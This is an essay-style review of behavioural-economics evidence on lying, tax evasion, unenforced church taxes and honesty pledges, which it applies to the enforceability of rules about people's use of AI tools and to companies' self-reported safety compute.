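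Other motives raised obedience less than one might expect. When jumping the light canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, obedience rose from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance of losing all the money left it at about 62%. The deterrence model predicts this, because breaking the rule still earned more money on average. A 90% chance raised obedience to 78%.

Unlike the rule in the die-roll experiment, this unenforced rule was verifiable, because the software recorded every click. Participants were anonymous, but anyone who wanted to seem obedient to the researchers had a reason to wait. Gächter and colleagues accept that people may have obeyed partly because the experimenter who set the rule wanted them to, but they regard this as part of what they are studying, since rules are demands by somebody. A contributor who has never met Gentoo's council may feel its demands less strongly.

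Expectations about others could affect honesty about as much as they affect obedience, even though Abeler and colleagues found no effect on lying. Gächter and colleagues compared expectations about 80 percentage points apart and found a 23-point difference in obedience. Abeler and colleagues shifted expectations by only 21 points. At the same rate, that would change behavior by about six points, which their experiment was too small to detect reliably, although their estimate leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

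### When the money matters more

If people weigh a gain against their aversion to lying, more of them should lie as the gain grows. For a long time, experiments did not show this. Tripling the payoffs in Zurich made no clear difference. In the pooled data, lying barely changed as the maximum gain rose from a few cents to $50. *High stakes* (Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues, 2018) also found that cheating was largely insensitive to a 500-fold increase in the stakes, and *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports a similar result for a broad British online sample. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that the aversion to lying grows with the sum, so taking $50 dishonestly may feel worse than taking ten cents.

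*Hitting Rock Bottom* (Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question in a poor country, found by contrast that many people lied, and that more lied when they could gain more. In the experiment, 5,664 Kenyans chose heads or tails in their minds, watched a toss of five coins, and only then said which side they had chosen. The more coins showed that side, the more they earned. An honest person would name the better-paid side half the time. When lying could gain them 40 shillings, 71.2% named it, so about 42% were cheating (2 × 0.712 − 1, the same formula as for randomized response). When it could gain them 200 shillings, 85.6% named it, and the estimated cheating rate was 71%. Across the experiment, the stakes ranged from about a third of the average daily income to one and a half times it.

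Hardship had an equally large effect. Alfonsi and colleagues randomly divided their participants into two waves of interviews, and by coincidence the Covid-19 crisis began between them. Median earnings fell by 51%, and the estimated cheating rate rose from 43% to 72%. The rate ranged from 29% with low stakes before the crisis to 86% with high stakes during it. The pandemic changed more than incomes, but cheating rose twice as much in cities, where earnings fell most, as in the countryside (38 points against 19). Asking participants about their savings and debts just before the game also increased cheating during the crisis but had no effect before it. The researchers found no sign that changes in health, religion or political attitudes were responsible.

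Smaller studies are less consistent. Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017) paid Indian online workers for each coin flip they reported as heads. Cheating increased as the reward rose to $3, then declined at the highest rewards. In *Large Stakes and Little Honesty* (Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim, 2017), Bangladeshi villagers advised a stranger in another village which of two options would pay the stranger more. The adviser earned more if the stranger chose the worse option. True advice fell from 66% with about a day's income at stake to 47% with six months' income at stake. Only 30 people advised at the higher stakes, and the researchers could see who lied, though the stranger could not.

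The Kenyan results are the most informative of these because the sample was large and the stakes were randomly assigned. They suggest that whether people lie depends on how badly they need the money, and that $50 may be too little to tempt a student in a rich country. People's reluctance to lie therefore seems real but limited. A rule that relies on it should work best when breaking the rule gains a person little, such as an hour saved by using a chatbot, and less well when a job or a degree is at stake.

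### Repeated temptation and convenient excuses

People usually have more than one chance to break a rule. Of the 111 Zurich students who took part a second time, 77% claimed four or five francs, compared with 52% of the same students the first time. They may have learned that nothing happens to liars, as in Lochner's model, where people fear arrest less after each offense that goes unpunished. They may also have come to believe that more of the others were lying, since students with experience of the game expected 48% of others to claim the top amount, while newcomers expected 28%.

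In the pooled data, by contrast, people who made many reports in one experiment lied somewhat less. But repetition also makes liars easier to catch. An honest person could easily report one winning coin toss, but would report 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts. Fewer than one person in 20 always claimed the winning side, according to Abeler and colleagues' website, which may reflect caution as much as honesty. The returning Zurich students made only one report per session, so they are a better guide to rules whose breaches never add up to a record, though they were tested only twice rather than tempted daily for years.

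People also cheat more comfortably when they have an excuse. The die-roll task gives them one, because participants roll again after the roll that counts. Someone who rolls a two and then a five can report the five, a number that did come up. Gächter and Schulz (2016) calculated that if everyone reported the better of two rolls, 30.6% would claim the top amount, 25% the next, and only 2.8% zero. *Society can have a strong influence on how honest we are*, the University of Nottingham's account of their experiments, describes this pattern as largely consistent with how people behaved around the world.

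If every student in Zurich had bent the rule a little, that could have produced an average claim of 3.47 francs, almost exactly the 3.52 they did claim. A group in which some people are entirely honest and others lie outright could produce the same average. The Zurich students cannot all have bent the rule a little, because more than twice as many as expected in that case admitted to rolling the number that paid nothing.

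Rules about AI usually leave more room for excuses than reporting a die roll does. A programmer who accepted a tool's suggestion for the end of a line may sincerely feel that the code is not "AI-generated". Abeler and colleagues note that their participants had to report a single number, so they could not be vague or leave anything out. When Leibbrandt and colleagues let some advisers say nothing, almost a fifth stayed silent. True advice became about 30% less likely but false advice did not become rarer, so the silent advisers were mostly people who would otherwise have told the truth. This is a reason to require people to answer a direct question about AI instead of relying on them to volunteer the information.

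### Groups and employers

In the experiments described so far, almost everyone decided alone. When a group discusses a lie, its members become witnesses, which could make lying more embarrassing, but they can also reassure one another that the lie is acceptable. Muehlheusser, Roider and Wallmeier (2015), in *Gender differences in honesty*, compared groups with individuals in the die-roll task. All-male and mixed groups lied more than all-female groups, although gender had not mattered in the same way for individuals. How individuals behave is therefore an uncertain guide to how a committee will behave, even in a task that takes a few minutes and involves no boss.

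There is even less evidence about lies told for an employer. Abeler and colleagues pooled studies that included bankers and other professionals, but the person who reported in these studies also collected the payoff. They left out experiments in which a person's pay depended on what other participants did, as it often does at work. The pooled data do offer some evidence about lies that cost someone else money. In nearly a dozen of the experiments, the money came from another participant, and people lied roughly as much as when the researchers paid.

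An employee who overstates how much computing power a company uses for safety research may gain only indirectly, through a bonus, a promotion or a manager's approval. That smaller gain should favor honesty. But the employee may be less reluctant to lie if they believe the lie protects colleagues' jobs, and the people whose opinion matters most to them may be colleagues who want the lie told. None of the experiments described here measures the net effect of these influences. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite a 2009 survey of European employees in which 70% agreed that their management was likely to cut corners in tough times, but the survey did not measure how often people lied.

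Unlike an individual, an organization can also spread a lie across several people. For example, a researcher might know that the promised computing power never arrived, but no one asks. A manager passes on a figure that includes machines reserved for other work, and a press officer publishes it in good faith. The press officer has then made a false statement without lying.

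## What tax returns show about unchecked honesty

Tax returns test honesty outside the laboratory, with real money at stake and a temptation that recurs every year. The same form often lists income the tax authority already knows about alongside income only the taxpayer knows about. A decorator may work for a company during the week and paint neighbors' kitchens for cash at weekends. The company reports the wages to the tax authority, but nobody reports the cash. Economists use the term third-party reporting when someone else gives the authority information about a person's conduct, as the company does here. If the decorator declared income purely out of conscience, they would report the cash as reliably as the wages.

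### The Danish audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen et al., 2010) describes an experiment with the Danish tax agency on about 42,800 people. Of these, 25,020 were employees, a group that included pensioners and the unemployed, and the rest were self-employed. The agency picked half of the sample at random and examined every item on the returns they filed in 2007, without warning them or telling them about the study. This took 21% of the agency's audit resources for the year. The agency did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have raised suspicion.

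Danish employers, banks and pension funds send most of their figures to the tax agency by the end of January. In March the agency mails taxpayers returns with those figures already filled in, and taxpayers can change them until May 1. Anyone who deletes a salary will almost certainly be caught, because the agency checks the final return against the reports.

The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and about 37% of the income that taxpayers alone were responsible for reporting. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so only about 1.8% of the total went undeclared. The summary of the version that Kleven and colleagues published in 2011 describes evasion as "close to zero" for the first kind of income and "substantial" for the second.

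Some of that contrast comes from honest mistakes. A pre-filled salary is much harder to get wrong than a list of business expenses, and auditors often cannot tell a mistake from fraud, which is why the agency rarely imposes fines. The two kinds of income also go partly to different people. Only 7.6% of filers had self-employment income, and people who care less about rules may prefer work without a payslip.

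The second year of the experiment helps with both problems because the agency varied the audit risk at random. A month before the 2008 deadline, it divided employees from both halves of the sample into three groups. It told one third that it would certainly audit their returns, told another third that it would audit half of their group, and sent the rest no letter. People who got a letter were more likely to raise the income on their pre-filled return, and a certain audit had more effect than an even chance of one. People whom the agency had audited in 2007 also declared more the following year, and almost all of the increase was income that nobody else reported. They had apparently raised their estimate of the risk, which is Lochner's learning process in reverse. A warned taxpayer may also check the figures more carefully, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole response.

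Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay most of their tax because they are unable to cheat, not because they are unwilling. Critics of the deterrence model had long pointed out that most people in rich countries pay even though audits are rare, and had credited patriotism, guilt or shame. The Danish agency audits only 4.2% of returns, but the audit rate matters little for salaries, which employers have already reported. Age, sex, church membership and place of residence predicted evasion only weakly compared with having income that nobody else reported.

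### Why people declared the rest

The same figures also look like evidence of a good deal of honesty. If people hid 37% of the income that only they could report, they still declared roughly two-thirds of it, even though an ordinary year's audits would have reached few of them.

People who declare only part of their cash income may do so out of caution, because a return that leaves out everything is more likely to attract attention than one that leaves out a little. Suppose a decorator earns $10,000 in cash and the tax rate is 40%. Hiding $4,000 saves $1,600 in tax, and hiding all of it saves $4,000. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 5% for the smaller sum and 70% for the whole, and that a decorator who is caught only has to pay the tax owed. Then hiding $4,000 saves $1,520 on average, and hiding everything saves $1,200. A decorator with no scruples therefore does better by declaring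 $6,000 than by declaring nothing.

Kleven and colleagues put this in general form. It pays to hide another dollar as long as

p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) < 1,

where p is the detection probability, θ is the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when the hidden sum rises by 1%. The formula shows how much work caution has to do. With p at 5% and no penalty, ε must reach 19 before an unscrupulous taxpayer stops. The risk might jump that sharply at the point where someone starts to hide a salary, but it is less obvious why it would do so halfway through a pile of cash receipts. So there is still room for conscience in the Danish figures, and no way to measure it.

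Auditors also find only part of what people hide. American officials estimated total evasion by multiplying what auditors found by 3.28, a factor from a 1976 survey of taxpayers. If the same factor applied to Danish self-reported income, the hidden share would rise from 37% to about 66%. Kleven and colleagues make no such correction because the factor is so badly measured, and they present their figures as lower bounds. Leaked bank records show some of what audits miss. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) combines random audits in Scandinavia with files from HSBC's Swiss private bank and from Mossack Fonseca, the firm behind the Panama Papers. It puts evasion at about 3% of taxes on average and about 30% among the richest 0.01%.

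### A church tax without checks

To measure how many people pay out of conscience, researchers studied a church tax in Bavaria that nobody enforced. Protestants there owe their local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. The church mails them a request, and they work out what they owe and transfer the money. The church has the right to compare their payments with state income tax records, which would expose every underpayment, but it had never done so before 2012. Compliance could therefore be verified, but a member deciding whether to pay faced the same risk as under a rule that nobody can check.

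Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, linked the church's records to the state's to see what each member had paid. Among members who got the usual letter in 2012, 20.9% paid at least as much as they owed, about 73% paid nothing, and 6% paid too little. The payers were not especially devout. Fewer than 9% of eligible members in these parishes attend services, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary by a research center that specializes in randomized trials.

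This rule did not depend on payers mistakenly fearing that the church was secretly checking. A randomly chosen group received a letter stating that nobody would verify their figures. Members who had underpaid the year before responded by underpaying slightly more, but the average unpaid share moved by less than one percentage point.

Generosity explains part of the result, since 44.5% of those who paid in full gave more than they owed. The others paid the exact amount for their income bracket. Dwenger and colleagues read this as a sense of duty toward the law, because someone who only wanted to support the parish would have no reason to stop at the legal sum. But a tax schedule can also work like a list of suggested gifts, so exact payment does not prove a sense of duty. A rough comparison with charities supports the duty reading. Fundraising letters usually bring in gifts from 2% to 5% of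 recipients, whereas about 27% of church members paid something. The experiment had no group that was asked to give without a legal duty, so the size of the duty's effect is a guess, but it was probably well above zero.

The payers also didn't stop paying as soon as they noticed that evaders faced no consequences. Members who paid in full in 2011 had done so in an average of 2.09 of the previous three years. Evaders were more consistent, having evaded in an average of 2.79 of those years.

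In Zurich, by comparison, about 39% of the students who rolled the number that paid nothing admitted it. The lower figure in Bavaria makes sense if people mind lying most of all. Church members had no declaration to file, so they could avoid the tax without lying, much as a contributor can break Gentoo's ban without lying.

### The tax on purchases from other states

American use tax comes closer to being an unverifiable rule. In most states, a resident who buys something from an out-of-state seller that does not charge sales tax owes the same amount directly to the state as use tax. For decades, states could not require sellers without a physical presence there to collect it, and they had no practical way to track millions of small purchases. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court called consumers' compliance "notoriously low".

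*Use Tax Collection on Income Tax Returns in Other States* (Manzi, 2015) gives 2012 figures for the 27 states that had a line for use tax on the income tax form. The share of returns that reported any use tax ranged from 0.2% in Mississippi and Rhode Island to 10.2% in Maine, with California at 0.7% and New York at 4.3%. These shares include returns from people who owed no use tax, so compliance among those who did owe it was higher by an unknown amount. If half of all filers owed some, compliance would have been about 20% in Maine and 0.4% in Mississippi. Maine was unusual in that it had run a campaign of television commercials and letters in 2006 and had at one time charged people who left the line blank.

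Many people fail to pay use tax because they have never heard of it or have kept no receipts. Unpaid use tax is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty, but it does show how a rule can fail when people barely know it. Reporting rose when states began to ask about the tax. Before Illinois put a line on its form, about 6,000 returns a year reported use tax, and in the first year with the line more than 200,000 did. In Massachusetts the number of people reporting rose from 200 to over 11,000. Even so, only 4.1% of returns in Illinois and 1.8% in Massachusetts reported any use tax in 2012.

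Fourteen of the states also required people who owed nothing to write "zero" or tick a box. To avoid reporting the tax, people who knew they owed it had to make a false statement rather than leave a blank, which ought to matter a great deal if people dislike lying. The share of returns reporting use tax was 2.0% in those states and 1.7% in the states that accepted a blank. The states differ in other ways, and someone who has never heard of use tax can write "zero" in good faith. Still, the small gap is a reason to expect less from a compulsory question than the laboratory evidence on lying suggests.

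Reminders did somewhat better. Anderson (2017), in *Paying the State Use Tax*, found that a postcard sent to income tax filers in Nebraska more than doubled the likelihood that they would report use tax, but the rate stayed extremely low. *Experimental Evidence on the Efficacy of Current Approaches to Increase Use Tax* reports an experiment with real money in which people were significantly more likely to pay if they received details of their own online purchases rather than just a description of the tax. The details may have helped honest people remember their purchases, but they may also have led everyone else to suspect that someone was tracking them.

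The lasting remedy came when the *Wayfair* ruling allowed states to make out-of-state sellers collect the tax. This moved the duty from shoppers to a much smaller number of companies that keep records of every sale.

### Letters that appeal to conscience

If a fifth of church members pay without any threat, appeals to duty might persuade more people to pay. Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod tested this in a controlled experiment in Minnesota, published in 2001. Some taxpayers received letters that appealed to fairness and to what other people do. The letters had no effect on compliance, according to Kleven and colleagues' summary.

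The same three economists also tested the threat of an audit in Minnesota, in an experiment with about 1,700 taxpayers. The threat did not work on everybody either. The response varied with income and with the opportunity to evade. Reported income seemed to fall among people with the highest incomes, though chance could explain the drop.

The Bavarian experiment allows a closer comparison because the church sent the different messages to similar people in the same year. The odds in the table are for underpaying versus paying the exact amount.

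| What the letter added | Compared with | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter text with the legal duty and the deadline on the front page | The usual letter | Odds of underpaying fell by about 29% |
| A statement that nobody checks | The short letter | No clear change in the odds |
| A 10%, 20% or 50% chance of a check | The statement that nobody checks | Odds of underpaying fell by about 24% |
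| The average sum that payers gave the year before | The short letter | Little |
| A reminder that the money funds the member's own parish | The short letter | Little |
| A chance of a cash prize or of public thanks in a newspaper | The short letter | Past evaders paid slightly less, past donors slightly more |

The clearer letter raised compliance about as much as the threat of a check. It also made the legal duty more prominent, so clarity may not explain the whole effect, but some of the people who had not paid evidently did not understand that they had to. The prizes seem to have backfired among evaders because they made a compulsory tax look voluntary.

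None of the letters changed behavior much. Even after the threats, most past evaders still paid nothing, and the unpaid share of what they owed fell by only about 3%. Stating a 50% chance of a check instead of 10% made little difference. A more specific threat worked better. When the church announced that it would check half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more, a cluster of payments appeared just above €10. People had paid enough to avoid the check, but not always the amount they owed.

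Dwenger and colleagues (2016) report no sign that threats insult honest people and make them less willing to pay, which is a common worry. Church members who had been paying voluntarily kept doing so after the church announced checks.

Moral messages have had some success elsewhere. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues found that moral appeals and information about what others do sped up tax payments in Britain. But those taxpayers were late in paying debts the authority already had on file, and getting someone to pay a known bill sooner is a different task from getting them to reveal income nobody knows about. Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan pooled many such letter experiments in a meta-analysis and found that messages about audits and penalties raise compliance more than moral ones do, by a few percentage points at most.

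Conscience still mattered, since the Bavarian payers had no other reason to pay. But the letters show that adding a paragraph does little to create a conscience in people who lack one. In a 2015 supplement, Dwenger and colleagues suggest an explanation from other economists: people form their views about public services over a lifetime, so a letter is unlikely to change them.

### What carries over to rules on AI use

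The largest difference in this evidence, between 0.3% and 37%, depends on whether a third party has already reported to the authority. For AI use, that third party would usually be the company that runs the chatbot, which holds a log of each conversation, or an employer that pays for the tool. At present neither sends anything to a journal or an open-source project, and most users would object if they did. AI use is therefore like the decorator's cash income, which nobody else reports. If the Danish result is any guide, one dependable outside record would improve compliance with a rule about AI use more than heavier penalties or sterner wording would.

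The third party also has to be independent of the person it reports on, because an employer and a worker can agree to keep wages off the books. Kleven and colleagues cite their own earlier argument that very small firms can sustain such a deal but large firms with proper business records cannot. A frontier developer's own statement about how it divides its computing power is like self-reported income. A bill from an outside cloud company would be closer to a wage report, as would the findings of an outside assessor with access to the records. The church tax adds the condition that someone has to check the information. The state had every member's income on file, but this was useless to the church until it decided to look.

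Tax also differs from contribution bans in other ways. Danes who hide cash income break a law and run a small risk of an audit, so the share they declare probably overstates compliance with rules that have neither legal force nor audits. The Bavarian figure is a better guide, but it also comes from people under a legal duty, who knew exactly how much they owed and could meet that duty with one bank transfer a year. A contributor who obeys a contribution ban has to give up the tool's help every time and gets nothing in return except having kept the rule. But people who volunteer for a project may care more about its rules than a lapsed Protestant does about a parish's.

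Partial compliance is also more useful in some cases than in others. Although four out of five members underpaid, the local tax still supplied about 9% of the parishes' revenue per member, and every euro helped. But if only a fifth of the people who would otherwise submit a chatbot's code obeyed a ban, maintainers would still have to treat every pull request (proposed change) as possibly AI-written.

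## Whether signing a pledge makes people more honest

The Bavarian church members who skipped their tax did not have to lie, because nobody asked them to declare anything. Institutions that cannot check whether people follow a rule often try to address this by having them sign a pledge or declaration. *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that universities use honor pledges, tax forms carry a statement that the figures are true, and every Fortune Global 500 company has a code of conduct that new staff must sign.

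A pledge can remind people of a rule just when they are tempted to break it. It can add a promise, so that anyone who breaks the rule also breaks their word. It can also take away an excuse, since a student who has typed "I promise not to visit other websites" can hardly claim to have thought that looking things up was fine. All three effects make it psychologically harder to lie. Many pledges also mention a penalty, which instead raises the punishment the signer expects.

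Pledges can also backfire. Some people respond to a restriction by wanting to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call reactance. Others may conclude that cheating must be common if the university needs signatures to prevent it.

### Two early findings that failed

Much of the enthusiasm for pledges goes back to experiments that Mazar, Amir and Ariely published in 2008. Participants earned money for each calculation problem they solved correctly in five minutes. The researchers graded one group, while another group graded itself and could inflate its score. According to *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2015), the students who graded themselves cheated less if they had first recalled the Ten Commandments or signed an honor code. Mazar and colleagues proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves,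 and that a moral reminder reduces that amount. In 2018 Verschuere and colleagues repeated the Ten Commandments experiment across many laboratories and could not confirm that the reminder made people more honest.

The second finding came from Shu, Mazar, Gino, Bazerman and Ariely, who reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before giving any information, than if they signed at the bottom. In 2020 all five, with two colleagues, reported that the result did not replicate. In 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published evidence of fraud in the data from one of the 2012 experiments, and the 2012 paper was then retracted.

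These failures removed the best-known evidence that a small moral nudge has a large effect, but they don't show that signing a pledge is useless. The 2012 study compared two places for a signature. Trying to recall the Ten Commandments involves no promise, and the commandments contain no specific rule about calculation problems.

### Signing something and agreeing to something

Cagala and colleagues tested whether signing a statement reduces cheating in an experiment with 833 people in Germany. A computer drew a number from one to six for each participant, who then reported it and earned €5 for reporting a five. Before the session, some participants signed the sentence "I hereby acknowledge the principles of ethically sound behavior." Others signed a promise not to break the rules, which mentioned possible exclusion from future experiments. Among the 691 people who did not draw a five, 32.5%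 of those who signed nothing cheated, compared with 31.1% and 31.3% in the two groups that signed.

In *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), three of the same researchers had earlier reported that a morally worded declaration increased truth-telling and a threatening one reduced it. Both effects disappeared when they redesigned the experiment and registered their plans in advance.

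The later result is also less decisive than its title suggests. With groups of this size, the experiment would not reliably have detected a drop in cheating of up to nine percentage points. Participants signed at the start of the session, then spent 15 minutes on a survey about inheritance tax before they had a chance to cheat. The declarations did not mention reporting a number. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a vague pledge signed early, and many pledges in use are of this kind.

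The participants could probably guess that the computer had recorded their draw. Cagala and colleagues cite a large online study by Schild and colleagues (2019) that varied whether the researchers could see each person's lies. Promising that their information was true made no clear difference among people whose lies the researchers could see, but it cut the estimated rate of dishonesty by eight percentage points among people whose lies nobody could see. The second group is closer to the position of someone under an unverifiable rule.

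A promise to do something definite can have a much larger effect. *Promises on the go* describes two experiments with 406 German students near a cafeteria. In the first, students received €4, and 63% of those who had promised to pay back at least half did so, although they faced no foreseeable consequences for breaking the promise. In a comparison group that chose whether to return money, 22% paid any back. In the second experiment, students agreed to stamp a postcard and mail it anonymously within a week. About 54% of those who explicitly promised did so, compared with 52% of those whose agreement left out the word "promise". The word made almost no difference, so the first result probably depended on the students having agreed to a particular act.

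*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested an oath to tell the truth on future managers. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% with the oath, but the drop could be due to chance. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the recipient than against lies that benefited both sides. An employee who overstates the company's safety record may well believe that doing so benefits both sides, so a pledge inside a company may do less to prevent it.

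### Pledges and warnings in exams

In August 2014, 409 engineering students in India took an unsupervised online exam in algorithms. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. One group took the ordinary exam. Another first had to type a promise not to visit websites or take help from others. The third read that the organizers might cancel their exam, close their course account and notify their college for doing either, and then had to type that they understood these consequences.

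The researchers looked for cheating in two ways. First, they compared the students' written answers with one another and with web pages, without knowing who had seen which message. Two students had submitted a passage about cowbirds from an ornithology journal, apparently because it was the top search result for "risky edges", a phrase in the question. Second, the researchers set up a website that came up first when anyone searched for the exact text of an exam question. It had a button for showing the answer, which led only to a fake timeout, while a cookie identified the student. This method missed students who searched on a phone, so the true rates of cheating were probably higher.

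Zhao and colleagues used a different method in two randomized studies at a university in eastern China. They included quiz questions that the blog post *honor codes work* describes as impossible for the students to solve without cheating, so a correct answer indicated cheating. The students received quiz booklets with different reminders and did not sign or promise anything. EdCentral, a British education site, reports the results, and the table shows the share of students who cheated in each experiment.

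| Experiment | No message | Pledge or statement of the rules | Message about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, August 2014 (404 students analyzed) | 34.4% | 25.5% (typed promise) | 15.5% (typed warning) |
| India, February 2015 (199 students analyzed) | 26.2% | No clear change | 12.9% (typed warning) |
| China, first study (260 students) | 54.2% | 31.8% (honesty policy) | 22.6% (two real cases of punished cheats) |
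| China, second study (510 students) | Not tested | Not tested alone | 26.6% (consequences only), 17.1% (with the policy), 15.6% (with real cases) |

The August exam in India leaves open whether typing a promise reduces cheating, though the promise is often counted as a failure. About 43 of 125 students cheated without a message and 35 of 137 with the promise. That nine-point gap could be chance, or a useful effect that the exam was too small to confirm. The second exam, in February, showed no sign of such an effect. The warning reduced cheating more than the promise did in August, and its effect in February was about as large, though less certain because fewer students took part. It also roughly halved cheating in an experiment in which researchers asked 2,378 paid online workers not to visit a certain website during a survey.

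In China, describing the rules to students lowered cheating by 22 percentage points without any promise. The lead researcher, Li Zhao, told OISE (2023), the University of Toronto's education school, that a simple prompt can help even students who already know the policy. A companion study found a smaller drop under supervision, from 68% without reminders to 55% with them. Three of the four groups in the second Chinese study also read that the quiz was a "trust exam". That message added little by itself. Among students who read only the trust message and the consequences, 24.0% cheated, compared with 26.6% of those who read only about the consequences.

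A field study of 296 students, *Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating*, gives another reason to doubt that expressions of trust can replace supervision. It tested the effect of telling students just before an exam that their teachers trust them. One university class took a supervised exam, and three took different unsupervised versions. The unsupervised students cheated significantly more. With only four classes, some of the difference may come from the classes themselves. The comparison also combines the absence of a supervisor with the messages, so it cannot show that trust messages do harm, only that they did not make up for the lack of supervision.

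Another randomized experiment, *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?*, found no significant difference in exam scores between students who had to acknowledge an honesty statement and those who did not. It used scores as a proxy for cheating, assuming that cheating raises scores. But in the first Indian exam, students who cheated averaged 30% while honest students averaged 40%, and none of the plagiarized answers was correct. If the students who cheat are weak and gain little from it, a pledge could stop many of them without changing the average score, so this null result is weak evidence against pledges.

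The most worrying result comes from *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024), a study of a German exam in which signing an honesty declaration doubled cheating compared with the control group, while close supervision eliminated it. *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019) outlines the method, which compares the multiple-choice answers of students who sat side by side with those of pairs who did not. Neighbors whose answers matched more than the other pairs' did had probably copied. Under normal supervision, at least 7.7% of neighboring pairs did so. Further experiments suggested that the declaration weakened students' sense that honesty was normal. These students had started with high expectations of one another, so the request for signatures may have been their first hint that others cheated.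 Godbey, however, found less copying on a multiple-choice exam in a class that signed an honor code than in a control group. A pledge's effect may depend on what students already believed about their classmates, and such beliefs are a large part of how honor codes work as institutions.

### Threats that nobody can carry out

Warnings reduced cheating more than promises did in India, but they are a poor fit for a rule that nobody can check, because they work by making people think they might be caught. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues chose penalties they could realistically have imposed, and they did catch 100 students in the first exam, though they punished none. A project that cannot tell a chatbot's code from a volunteer's would be threatening penalties it could not enforce.

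A bluff may work for a while, but in Lochner's model bolder people test it and find that nothing happens. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues raise a similar doubt in a shorter report on the first exam, *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses* (2015). They expect that students who repeatedly see the same warning may become numb to it, and that some will cheat anyway if detection or punishment is difficult.

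*Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates* compares two warnings. Telling students that their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect on cheating. Telling students that their teachers had caught them and put them on a watch list cut their later attempts by at least 65%. An authority that cannot detect violations can give only the first kind of warning.

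### Twenty-one oaths

By 2024, researchers had tested many pledges that rely on conscience, with mixed results. One meta-analysis combined 124 results and found that pledges increased honesty by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for the likelihood that disappointing results went unpublished lowered this to as little as 0.14. A later series of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found an effect of 0.13, although the oath increased dishonesty in one of its studies.

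The largest comparison of honesty oaths is *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. A group of 44 researchers proposed 98 ideas, narrowed them to 20 oaths and added a plain one for comparison. They tested these 21 oaths against no oath on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants sorted numbers into odd and even, earned an average of 49 pence, and reported their income. A 35% tax on the reported income went to the Red Cross. The software recorded everyone's true earnings, so the researchers could tell who had lied, but lying carried no penalty.

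| What participants declared | Average share of income reported | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| The plain oath, to give honest information "in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The plain oath, and that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The plain oath, and that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
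| The plain oath, and "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| The plain oath, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The plain oath, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of income that people reported, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath, which was also one of the simplest, named the exact thing that people might lie about. It cut the share of liars from 31.3% to 18.5%. It also raised the reported share of income by 7.4 points in the raw averages, and the estimate stayed the same after a correction for the luck that probably helped the top-ranked oath. Oaths about character, honor and trust did little. The researchers who designed the oaths could not predict which would work best.

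The effect of the wording is less certain. On the study's main measure, the share of income reported, no oath did significantly better than the plain one after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The difference is clearer in the share of people who lied, which was 27.5% of 955 people with the plain oath and 18.5% of 999 with the best one. Chance alone would not plausibly produce a gap that large, even for the best of 20. It would still be reassuring if the same oath did best in a second study.

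People may cheat less after reading a friendly message that contains no rule and no promise, so part of an oath's effect may come from the interruption. *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 1,232 people solved anagrams online for a reward after seeing either no message or one of 45 motivational messages, such as "It's up to you how you tackle these challenges." The messages reduced the share who cheated on every item from 33% to 19% and raised the share who never cheated from 53% to 63%. (The share who cheated on some items therefore rose from 14% to 18%.) Messages based on 15 different psychological ideas had practically the same effect, but with only about 80 people per idea, the experiment was too small to reveal differences like those between the oaths.

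Zickfeld and colleagues did not compare their oaths with the same sentences presented as plain information, so they cannot say how much the promise adds to the reminder. Their results best fit the third function of a pledge, since the two most successful oaths made it hardest for people to tell themselves that they were not really lying.

### How long the effect lasts

Half of the participants with an oath saw it before the sorting task, and they reported 85.0% of their income. The other half saw it just before they reported their income, and they reported 87.4%. People with no oath reported 82.3%. The oath's effect was therefore about half as large when it came before the sorting, which took two minutes at most. Participants may have forgotten the oath, or they may have thought it was about the sorting. Either way, a student who signs a pledge on arrival at university, or a contributor who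 accepts one on joining a project, does so long before any temptation to break it.

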